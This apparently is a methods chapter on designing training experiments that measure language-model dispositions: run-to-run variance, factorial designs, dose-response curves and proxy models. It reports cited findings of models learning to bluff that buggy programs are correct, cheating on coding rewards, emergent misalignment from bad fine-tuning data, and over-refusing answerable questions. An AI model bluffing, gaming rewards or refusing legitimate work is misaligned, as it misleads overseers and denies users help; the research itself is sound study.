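A judge can also create a difference by reacting to something irrelevant. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to reason in Greek and had a language model judge their grammar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at first seemed to get worse, since 32 of 57 answers passed before training and only 23 of 58 passed after. A software bug had left a stray marker at the start of its answers, and the judge treated the marker as bad Greek. With the bug fixed, 40 of 58 passed.

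### Three data draws and eight seeds

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured several of these sources separately. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent, which operates websites from screenshots, to correct particular mistakes, such as repeatedly failing to click the "Remote" filter on a copy of the job site Indeed. They then measured how often the trained agent took the right action on screenshots from new attempts. For each of three tasks, they collected three independent batches of training data and trained on each batch with the same eight seeds.

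Their standard deviations imply the following shares of the total variance.

| Task | Mean rate | Data draw | Training seed | Residual | Test screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing an order | 0.79 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Click the right form field | 0.72 | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click the "Remote" filter | 0.29 | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

Testing the same trained agent again gave the same result, so test sampling contributed almost nothing.

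Repeating a run with a new seed can be informative even though the seed share is small, because that share only measures whether a seed does well or badly with all three batches. If a seed does well with one batch and badly with another, the difference goes into the residual, along with any randomness that the seed doesn't control. When Sahu and Pandey retrained one unchanged configuration, its score went from 0.05 to 0.86. Rerunning the "Remote" task on the same data with a new seed would involve both the seed and residual components, which have a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.25$. The standard deviation for the data draw is 0.26, so a new seed could change the result about as much as a new batch.

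Measuring the effect of a prompt property, such as difficulty, requires several independently drawn sets of prompts of each kind. An experimenter who trains eight models on one set of hard problems and eight on one set of easy problems has measured only the effect of those two sets. Subsamples of a single batch can understate how much results vary. When Sahu and Pandey used them instead of independent batches, the standard deviation on the "Remote" task halved from 0.36 to 0.18, and no runs failed almost completely.

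These figures may not apply to reasoning RL, because the training relied heavily on imitating another model's corrections. Three batches also give only a rough estimate of how much batches vary.

Of ten runs on the "Remote" task, about 40% ended near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, although a formal test for two clusters was inconclusive ($p = 0.07$). An earlier draft of the paper had concluded from a score of 0 out of 14 that training could not teach this click, but five seeds then gave 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. If a disposition varies like this, the share of runs in which it appears is more informative than its mean across runs.

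### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ models on each of two prompt sets, and runs on the same set have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, $\Delta$ has to be about $1.96 + 0.84$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

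$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\Delta = 0.18$, the formula gives about 44 runs per arm, or 88 in total. Sahu and Pandey estimate about 46 per arm for the same $\Delta$, the gap between their two clicking tasks (0.71 and 0.53). The small discrepancy is probably due to rounding, since using the tasks' standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.35 in the formula gives 46. They calculate that with one run per arm and this much noise, a true gain of 7.7 points would appear as a loss 33–44% of the time.

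The easiest way to find out whether $\sigma = 0.3$ is typical is to repeat an unchanged recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this after building five further training corpora to improve their Greek models' accuracy. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times by supervised learning, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning | Length of the reasoning (words) |
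|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 1.00 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 1.00 | 152 |

The 7.7-point range in accuracy was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and they say the extra runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but that estimate comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Even if 4.4 is right, they would have needed about 40 runs per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a 3.2-point effect.

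The other columns show that dispositions can vary much less or much more than accuracy. The measure of reasoning language did not change, though it was already at its maximum and could hardly vary. The rate of omitting the final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A noise floor measured for one disposition therefore can't be used for another.

Some reinforcement learning results vary far less between runs. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports five GRPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a standard deviation of 0.72 points in average accuracy. With that much variation, about nine runs per arm would be enough to detect a 1-point difference. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write code on data filtered in three ways, with three seeds each. Accuracy was almost the same with the strictest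 filter as with no filter (61.7% and 61.6%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2). But three seeds were enough to show a consistent difference in behavior: models trained with the strictest filter more often wrote programs that exceeded their resource limits.

### Why a thousand test prompts do not replace a second run

Testing a model on more prompts gives a better estimate of that model's disposition, but not of what the recipe would produce next time. Suppose an experimenter trains $R$ models, each on a fresh draw of prompts with a new seed, and gives each one $M$ test prompts. Ignoring variation from the choice of test prompts, which every model shares, the average rate has variance

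$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{RM}.$$

Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be 0.10 and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ be 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. One run with 1,000 test prompts gives a standard deviation of 0.101. Increasing the number of test prompts to 10,000 reduces it only to 0.100, while using two runs with 1,000 test prompts each reduces it to 0.072.

Sahu and Pandey's paper shows how treating test items as runs can mislead. For the five seeds on the "Remote" task, they pooled 105 test results and reported a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63. Three of the five runs scored above that interval and two below it. An interval based on the five run averages goes from about 0.05 to the maximum of 1. It is only approximate, because the runs form two clusters, but it reflects how little five such runs can establish. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations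 with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes the better practice of averaging the results within each seed, then calculating uncertainty from those averages.

Testing each trained model more times modestly reduces the number of training runs needed. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small networks to find objects in a grid world, with 30 seeds for each of two designs. Detecting a 5-point gap in success would take 43 pairs of runs with one round of testing and 36 pairs with three. More testing helped much more when the outcome was a verdict on whether a network had "acquired" the task. New rounds of testing changed that verdict for 8 of 30 trained networks, because a small change in score could move a network across the threshold. It's better to report a rate, for example that a model checks 41% of its answers, than to use a cutoff to decide whether it has acquired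 the habit.

### Five factors in 32, 16 or 8 runs

If each comparison needs many runs, testing one property at a time soon becomes impractical. A factorial design uses every run in several comparisons. For example, an experimenter might choose two levels for each of five factors.

| Factor | Low level (−1) | High level (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Easy | Hard |
| Subject | Mathematics | Code |
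| Answer format | Number | Text |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO |
| Starting model | X | Y |

A full design trains one model for each of the $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The main effect of difficulty is the average of the 16 hard runs minus the average of the 16 easy ones. Both groups contain the same mixture of subjects, formats, algorithms and starting models, so these can't explain the difference. Dividing the same 32 runs by each of the other factors in turn gives the other four main effects.

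With $N$ runs, each average covers $N/2$ of them, so a main effect has standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.3$, 16 runs give each estimated effect a standard error of 0.15. Changing one factor at a time would take 48 runs for the same precision, with 8 for the baseline and 8 for each change. But 0.15 is still large for a rate between 0 and 1, and an effect would have to be about 0.42 or more for the 16 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 0.18 with the same probability would take about 88 runs, as many as the two-arm comparison, but those runs would test all five factors.

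A half fraction runs only 16 of the 32 combinations. With the levels coded as in the table, the experimenter keeps the combinations whose five values multiply to +1. In these runs, the value for difficulty always equals the product of the other four. The estimated effect of difficulty therefore includes the four-way interaction of the other factors, and the design can't separate the two. Statisticians call this aliasing. Each two-way interaction is likewise aliased with a three-way interaction. Main effects and two-way interactions are not aliased with one another, so they are easy to interpret if the higher-order interactions are small.

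Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this design to test five changes to the architecture and training of small language models, with two seeds for each of the 16 combinations. One change, a gate in the attention layers, reduced prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change to the baseline. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it made almost no difference, increasing the error by 0.0018. An experimenter who ran only an ordinary ablation would therefore have recommended the gate.

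Running each combination with a second seed also made it possible to estimate noise directly. One run per combination gives 16 numbers, and estimating the average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions uses all of them, leaving none for estimating noise. Sengupta's first noise estimate, based on how widely the effects themselves varied, was about six times as large as the noise measured from repeated runs. With the better estimate, a fourth main effect and several interactions became distinguishable from zero.

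A quarter fraction needs only 8 runs, but it can't separate main effects from two-way interactions. One version sets the algorithm's value to difficulty times subject and the starting model's value to difficulty times answer format.

| Run | Difficulty | Subject | Answer format | Algorithm | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Mathematics | Number | PPO | Y |
| 2 | Hard | Mathematics | Number | GRPO | X |
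| 3 | Easy | Code | Number | GRPO | Y |
| 4 | Hard | Code | Number | PPO | X |
| 5 | Easy | Mathematics | Text | PPO | X |
| 6 | Hard | Mathematics | Text | GRPO | Y |
| 7 | Easy | Code | Text | GRPO | X |
| 8 | Hard | Code | Text | PPO | Y |

Suppose easy mathematics and hard code both lead to 40% self-checking, hard mathematics and easy code both lead to 30%, and the algorithm has no effect. All four PPO runs would show 40% and all four GRPO runs 30%, so the experimenter would attribute to PPO a difference that the prompts caused. Repeating the eight runs would measure the difference more precisely but would not correct this mistake. Eight runs can help to choose factors for a larger experiment, but they are a poor basis for a causal claim.

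Runs that fail or exceed the budget can also unbalance a balanced design. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports completing only 167 of 242 planned configurations and leaving out one level of a factor. After such losses, an experimenter has to recheck which effects the remaining runs can separate.

### When the effect of the prompts depends on the algorithm

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose four recipes produce these rates of self-checking:

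| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30% | 30% |
| GRPO | 30% | 50% |

Suppose self-checking rises by 20 points when a team switches from easy prompts with PPO to hard prompts with GRPO, but neither change has any effect alone. If the team changed the prompts first, the algorithm would seem responsible for the whole rise. If it changed the algorithm first, the prompts would seem responsible. There is no correct way to divide the 20 points between the two changes. The average effect of difficulty, 10 points, is also misleading, because the effect is 0 points with PPO and 20 with GRPO.

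The team could still correctly claim that hard prompts raised self-checking by 20 points under GRPO, but saying "the data did it" suggests that the same prompts would have a similar effect in another recipe, which the team can't know without varying the recipe. Interactions also take many runs to measure. The difference between the prompt effects under two algorithms has a standard error of $4\sigma/\sqrt N$, twice that of a main effect. With 16 runs and $\sigma = 0.3$, that is 0.30, so failing to find an interaction would be very weak evidence that there isn't one.

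The effect of prompts can also depend on the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave two starting models random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics, as it had for Shao and colleagues. A version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school problems, but lost only two or three points on tests of general knowledge and instruction following. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three of OLMo's scores collapsed, while Qwen gained little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Variety may not fully explain the difference, because the varied sets were also a hundred times larger and their prompts repeated far less often. An experiment with two starting models can detect this dependence only for those two, and rankings of algorithms can reverse as models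 grow.

An apparent interaction may also be noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that removing the half of their data that had no reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.9 points, averaged over 15 runs. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 5.6 points, but they compared only one run with that half and one without it. Two runs of the same Qwen recipe differed by more than 5.6 points.

### Shared seeds, advance plans and many dispositions

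Experimenters can remove some noise by using the same seeds in every arm and analyzing the differences within pairs. Sengupta gave all configurations with the same seed identical batches of data. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance is common to both members of a pair, the number of runs needed falls by that fraction, so $\rho = 0.5$ would reduce 44 runs per arm to 22. Sahu and Pandey's figures suggest that sharing seeds alone would save few runs, while sharing the data draw could save more. An experimenter comparing hard and easy prompts can't use the same prompts in both arms, but could sample one set of problems and write an easy and a hard version of each.

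Pre-registration means fixing the hypotheses, measures and rules for a conclusion before seeing the results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for a later round of reasoning RL on their Greek model. They tested whether a reward could teach the model to follow an instruction to reason in English when the question was in Greek. They would call the habit trainable only if compliance rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%, and would report no effect if it rose by less than 5. Compliance rose from 44.8% to 53.9%, while a control with random rewards ended at 44.1%. Under their rule, they could say only that the habit had responded to the reward, not that it was trainable. They trained one model per reward, so they couldn't tell how much of the 9-point rise was due to chance.

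A minimum effect size also stops a small but statistically significant difference from counting as support. Reveron-Fonseca predicted that a network with memory would beat a memoryless network with a clock by at least 15 points. The gap was statistically significant but only 3.3 points, so the paper reports the prediction as unsupported.

Advance plans matter more when an experimenter measures many dispositions. Romero and colleagues' catalogue has 28. If a change of prompts affected none of them, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{28}$, or about 76%. Holm's correction, which Reveron-Fonseca used, keeps this chance to at most 5%. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.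 For 28 dispositions, the first threshold is about 0.0018. Replacing 1.96 in the formula for $n$ with the matching value, 3.12, doubles the 44 runs per arm to about 88. Naming two or three main dispositions in advance and treating the rest as exploratory therefore requires fewer runs.

The correction works only if the p-values reflect variation between runs. With one model per arm they don't, and a lucky run may pass even the stricter threshold. Getting small p-values from a test based on runs takes enough runs. One such test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear if the sign of each pair's difference were random. With five pairs, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than $2/2^5$, or about 0.06, even if all the differences point the same way. Reaching 0.0018 takes at least 11 pairs.

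## Training at several doses of one prompt property

A comparison of two training sets can miss an effect that a larger change would reveal. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused almost none of their unanswerable test problems. After training on a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems, its average refusal rate on three tests rose to about 0.9.

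A dose-response study trains at several levels of one property and measures the disposition at each level. Two levels show only the direction of the effect between them. More levels can also reveal a threshold below which the property has little effect, saturation (a larger dose adds nothing), or reversal (a larger dose undoes the effect). OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment tested only a 5% dose, so it could not show whether 1% would have been enough or whether 20% would have done harm.

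### A curve with four parameters

A common way to summarize a ladder is to fit an S-shaped curve:

$$y(d) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (d_{50}/d)^h}.$$

Here $d$ is the dose, such as the percentage of prompts that are unanswerable, and $y$ is the rate of the disposition. $L$ is the rate at zero dose, and $U$ is the rate that the curve approaches at high doses. At dose $d_{50}$, the rate is halfway between $L$ and $U$. The exponent $h$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $h = 1$, the rate changes fastest at the lowest doses and then levels off. With $h = 4$, the rate stays near $L$ at low doses and then changes quickly around $d_{50}$, which looks like a threshold.

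The steepness is hard to estimate. For example, two quite different curves, both with $L = 0.15$ and $U = 0.95$, fit Shi and colleagues' approximate figures for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Unanswerable problems in training | Reported refusal rate | Curve with $h=2$, $d_{50}=4.8\%$ | Curve with $h=4$, $d_{50}=6.9\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1% | Below 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 5% | Not tested | 0.57 | 0.32 |
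| 10% | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The curves differ most between 1% and 10%, where there were no runs. Training at 5% would have been more informative than training at both 30% and 50%.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) shows this with compute in place of dose. A power law fitted to part of a long run predicted that performance would reach 1.0, while an S-shaped curve predicted 0.645. The run leveled off near 0.65. That fit used about 75 evaluations, whereas a dose experiment may have five or six points, so an experimenter needs at least one or two doses on the plateau before trusting an estimate of $U$. The four-parameter curve also can't rise and then fall, so it will hide any such reversal in the data.

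### How many levels and repeats

A curve with four parameters can usually fit results at four dose levels exactly, so testing the curve takes at least five. Distinguishing a threshold from a straight line also depends on where the levels are placed. In an invented example, the rate of self-checking rises from 10% to 70%, either in a straight line or at a threshold.

| Hard prompts in training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
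|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Threshold near 20% | 10 | 12 | 40 | 68 | 70 |

An experimenter who trained only at 0%, 20% and 40% would see the same three numbers in both cases. With all five levels, a useful test statistic is

$$T = y_0 - 2y_{10} + 2y_{30} - y_{40},$$

which is zero for any straight line and 52 for the threshold. If runs at the same dose have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and there are $n$ runs per level, $T$ has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{10/n}$. An 80% chance of detecting the threshold requires 52 to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

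$$n = 10\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{52}\right)^2.$$

This gives 3 runs per level when $\sigma$ is 10 points, 12 when it is 20 and 27 when it is 30. A fourth run is advisable in the first case, because the experimenter has to estimate $\sigma$ from very few runs. Four runs at each end would be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 70%, even when $\sigma$ is 30. A sensible plan is therefore to start with one run at each of several widely spaced doses, such as 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and then add repeats and any extra levels where the rate changes fastest.

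### Effective dose

The horizontal axis needs as much care as the vertical one. Under GRPO, the effective dose of one kind of prompt is its share of the informative groups, those with both right and wrong answers. If this kind makes up a share $w$ of the data and yields an informative group with probability $q_1$, while the other prompts do so with probability $q_0$, the effective dose is

$$\frac{w\,q_1}{w\,q_1 + (1-w)\,q_0}.$$

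Suppose hard prompts make up 10% of the data and have a pass rate of 1/16, the rest have a pass rate of 1/2, and the model answers each prompt eight times. Out of 1,000 prompts, the 100 hard ones produce about 40 informative groups and the other 900 produce about 893. The hard prompts' effective dose is 40/933, or about 4.3%. To raise it to 10%, hard prompts would have to make up about 21% of the data.

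The effective dose drifts as the model improves, even if the dataset stays the same.

| Stage of training | Pass rate, hard prompts | Pass rate, other prompts | Effective dose of hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/16 | 1/2 | 4.3% |
| Middle | 1/2 | 15/16 | 21% |
| Late | 15/16 | 99/100 | 37% |

A figure calculated before training applies only to the first few steps. The trainer already computes every reward, so it can log the number of informative groups from each kind of prompt with almost no extra computation.

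However, the logged dose is partly a result of the training. If two runs with 10% hard prompts diverge by chance, the one that learns faster will also log a different effective dose. Plotting the disposition against the logged dose would then mix cause and effect. It is safer to compare runs by their assigned dose and use the log to explain unexpected results. The experimenter could instead keep drawing prompts until each batch contained a fixed share of informative groups from each kind of prompt, which would make the effective dose the assigned treatment.

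Effective dose may also explain why training on unanswerable problems might have a threshold. If only refusals are rewarded, the pass rate on these problems is the refusal rate. When the model refuses once in 100 attempts, only 8% of the problems produce an informative group. As refusals become more common, so do informative groups, and learning speeds up. A low-dose run may end before that point. Training it for longer would show whether the threshold depends on the dose or the length of training.

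### Unanswerable mathematics at five doses

Shi and colleagues trained four models at doses of 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50%. The refusal rates below are averages over three sets of unanswerable questions, and accuracy is an average over five sets of answerable math problems.

| Starting model | Refusal at 0–1% | Refusal at 10% | Refusal at 50% | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
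| Qwen2.5-7B | Below 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.55 at 0%, 0.45 at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.1–0.2 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 | 0.50–0.53 at all doses |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.49 at 1–30%, 0.43 at 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2–0.25 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.36 at 0%, 0.25 at 50% |

At the 10% dose, refusal was already close to its ceiling in two of the models, but not in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. That model may have shown no response at 10% because it seldom refused at the start of training, which would have made its effective dose low. PPO, the algorithm used in these runs, can't reinforce refusals that the model never produces.

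The cost in accuracy has at least two possible causes. At 50%, the model gets half as much practice on answerable problems. It may also refuse problems that it could have solved. Consider a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. If a share $d$ of the problems is unanswerable, refusing earns an average reward of $d$, and answering earns $(1-d)s$, where $s$ is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Refusing pays more when

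$$s < \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

At a dose of 10%, refusing is worthwhile only on problems that the model would solve less than 1 time in 9. At 30%, the limit rises to 3 times in 7, and at 50% refusing everything is never worse than answering. Real models can partly tell answerable from unanswerable problems, so they need not refuse that often, but the incentive to refuse hard problems still grows with the dose. To separate the two causes, Shi and colleagues could count refusals on the answerable tests and train one more model on half of the answerable problems and no unanswerable ones.

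The shape of the curve also depends on when the experimenter measures it. The two instruction-tuned models often plateaued within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. A test at step 50 would have made Qwen2.5-7B look much less responsive than it was.

### Unanswerable questions for a search agent

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and made 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training questions unanswerable. One series of runs started from the instruct model, and another from a version that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. A language model judged the answers, so the experiment is slightly outside reasoning RL as defined here.

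| Unanswerable questions in training | Correct, no imitation | Refused, no imitation | Wrong, no imitation | Refused, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 52.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 17.3% | 1.8% |

All the test questions had answers, so a higher refusal rate was not necessarily better. Without imitation, raising the dose from 10% to 20% reduced wrong answers by 17.5 points and correct answers by 5.8 points. Raising it from 20% to 30% reduced wrong answers by another 10.9 points and correct answers by another 12.0. The refusal rate was still rising at the highest dose, but the last increase was not worthwhile because it removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

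At that dose, the model refused 75% of the questions in MuSiQue, the hardest of the three tests, and 37% of those in HotpotQA, where it had been most accurate. The incentive to refuse hard problems would produce this pattern. A curve of refusal against dose therefore depends on which questions the experimenter asks.

For the model first trained by imitation, the curve was almost flat. A low effective dose may explain this, because the model refused essentially no test questions before reinforcement learning. If it also rarely refused the unanswerable training questions, few groups of sampled answers contained a refusal that training could reinforce. The model could still learn to refuse, since its refusal rate reached 23.9% when Zhang and colleagues instead gave a reward of 0.2 for any refusal.

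Each dose has only one reported result, so the noise is hard to judge. Another run after imitation, also with no unanswerable questions and no reward for refusing, ended with a refusal rate of 1.2%. If its recipe was otherwise the same as that of the 0% run, chance could easily explain the rise to 1.8% at the highest dose, but not the rise to 52.2% without imitation.

*Omni-Persona* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and sound. The model correctly abstained on 0.6% of unanswerable test examples when its training included none, and on 63.0% when about half of its training examples were unanswerable. However, it also abstained wrongly more often in the second case. A smaller share of unanswerable examples gave a better balance than an equal mixture.

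### Incorrect answers in supervised fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how much bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. This part of their work used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers, rather than reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share of answers that contained insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, so the dose was in the answers rather than the prompts. They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

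Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were incorrect, but with the code data it appeared only at 75%. Wang and colleagues also tracked an internal feature that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It became noticeably more active at 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The model may change gradually, with the threshold coming from the measurement. The grader applies a cutoff, so answers could get somewhat worse without affecting the score, and a small test can miss rare behavior. Alternatively, the feature may have to reach a certain strength before it affects behavior at all. Scoring the same answers on a continuous scale would help separate these explanations.

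These percentages are a poor guide to reasoning RL because in imitation training every example pushes the model toward that example's answer, while under GRPO many prompts contribute nothing. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, but their graders rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers throughout each run, so the runs cover only the lowest and highest doses.

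### Different tests for the same programming problems

*Correctness vs Efficiency* keeps the text of its programming prompts the same and varies which tests a program has to pass to earn the reward. At the most lenient of six levels, only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters count. The limit rises tenfold at each level after that, and the strictest level includes every test. A slow program can pass small tests and run out of time on large ones, so the lenient levels reward inefficient solutions.

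The experimenters gave 32-billion-parameter models the same hard problems with every test included. The table counts answers that exceeded the time or memory limit.

| Largest input tested in training | Reasoning only | With a Python tool | With a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ characters | 153 | 140 | 139 |
| $10^3$ | 167 | 139 | 131 |
| $10^4$ | 157 | 126 | 114 |
| $10^5$ | 158 | 109 | 89 |
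| $10^6$ | 124 | 99 | 80 |
| No limit | 104 | 89 | 69 |

The three columns have different shapes. Reasoning-only models barely changed until the tests included inputs longer than $10^5$ characters, while those with a Python tool or a terminal improved earlier and more steadily. (The totals aren't comparable across columns, because the models had ten attempts per problem in the first and five in the last.)

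The paper repeats the reasoning-only experiment with three seeds at three of the levels, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model exceeded its resource limits on 17.3% of hard-problem attempts with a limit of $10^3$ (standard deviation between seeds 1.3 points) and on 8.7% with all tests (0.9 points). Wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5% to 49.0%, so stricter tests barely changed the share of problems solved. The 7-billion-parameter models showed the same trade-off. The direction of the effect is therefore well established, but three levels are too few to confirm the apparent threshold.

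That threshold might also depend on the scale of the axis. Each level allows inputs ten times longer, but the levels don't add equal numbers of tests. A curve that bends sharply on this scale could be straight when plotted against the share of tests included. The number of tests would also be a bad measure of dose, because training on an older dataset with more tests but smaller inputs led to resource failures on 28.9% of hard-problem attempts, compared with 15.8% for the newer dataset.

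Some of the failed programs had hidden bugs and were not just slow. Given 100 times as much time, only 16–40% of them passed every test, and most of the rest still ran out of time. The order of the levels stayed the same after the experimenters moved the programs with hidden bugs to the other category, using a language model to judge the unresolved cases.

As with refusal, the effect took time to appear. All six reasoning-only models behaved alike at step 400, but by step 3,600 their behavior differed in order of dose.

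### What has to stay fixed, and what moves with the model

If the dataset's size is fixed, adding one kind of prompt means removing another, so the curve depends on what the experimenter cuts. In a dataset with three subjects, more mathematics could mean less code, less science or less of both, and each choice could produce a different curve. Keeping all the original prompts and adding new ones avoids this but increases the amount of training. Reaching 50% unanswerable problems this way would double the dataset. An experimenter who suspects that the removed prompts matter can train at every dose twice, cutting a different subject each time.

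Total training should be the same at every dose. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) is a good example, although it varies the reward and the instructions instead of the mixture. Its four reinforcement learning conditions use the same questions in the same order, with the same number of updates and generated answers. Two of the conditions pair each question with several thresholds for deciding whether to answer or abstain. One uses the stated threshold in the reward, while the other always uses a threshold of 0.75. Comparing the two isolates the effect of matching the reward to the instruction.

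The curve may also shift when the starting model changes. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured such a shift in *Honesty Is a Race*, although they varied the reward and not the prompts. In one task, their models judged whether a program was correct. Claiming that it was correct always earned a reward of $b$, because the reward function did not check the claim. Reporting a bug earned a reward of $r$ if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If the starting model finds such an input with probability $p$ when it tries, honesty about buggy programs earns more reward on average when $pr/b > 1$.

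Across seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics, no run above the predicted threshold ended in near-total bluffing, though some runs slightly below it also stayed honest. A larger $p$ lowers the payoff ratio $r/b$ at which honesty wins. Further training of one logic model raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77, which lowered the predicted threshold from about 1.52 to about 1.30. At one payoff, all three runs from the further-trained model stayed honest, while none of the three from the original model did.

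In the same experiments, two code models trained with $pr/b$ at 2 recognized correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of them, because the large reward for finding bugs had made them report bugs that weren't there. Runs just above the threshold also moved toward bluffing before they recovered, so a test early in training would have shown the effect in the wrong direction.

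Dividing the dose by something measured on the starting model, as Bottman and Oblomkov in effect do with $p$, may bring curves from different models closer together, but it won't remove every difference. *SimHack* (2026), which records 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, reports that the point at which detectable cheating begins depends on the training recipe and chance as well as on the model's initial tendency to cheat.

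## Small models and artificial tasks as stand-ins

Measuring a dose-response curve can take dozens of training runs, and few teams can afford that many on a large model. An experimenter can instead train a proxy model, which is smaller or cheaper, and assume that the result carries over to the target, the model the question is about. The experimenter can also save money by replacing realistic training problems with artificial ones that are easier to control. Both shortcuts rely on external validity, and how much of the result has to carry over depends on the question.

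### What a proxy has to get right

Let $\tau_k(s)$ be the effect that a change $k$ to the training prompts has on a disposition in a model of size $s$. An experimenter might make three assumptions about a proxy, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption | Meaning | What it lets the experimenter predict |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | $\tau_k(\text{proxy})$ and $\tau_k(\text{target})$ are both positive or both negative | Whether the change raises or lowers the disposition |
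| Same ranking | If $\tau_j > \tau_k$ in the proxy, then $\tau_j > \tau_k$ in the target | Which of several changes raises it most |
| Same size | $\tau_k(\text{proxy}) = \tau_k(\text{target})$ | How much it will rise |

A proxy that gets every effect size right also ranks the options correctly, and a correct ranking gives the right signs if "change nothing" is one of the options.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely responded to the 10% dose of unanswerable problems. As a proxy for Qwen2.5-7B, it would have given the right sign, perhaps by luck, but greatly underestimated the size of the effect. The sign was more consistent in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, where stricter tests had the same kind of effect at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

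### Rankings of pretraining data

Much of the evidence on rankings comes from pretraining, where teams routinely use small models to choose between datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters to compare 23 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering or removal of duplicates. They tuned the larger models' settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

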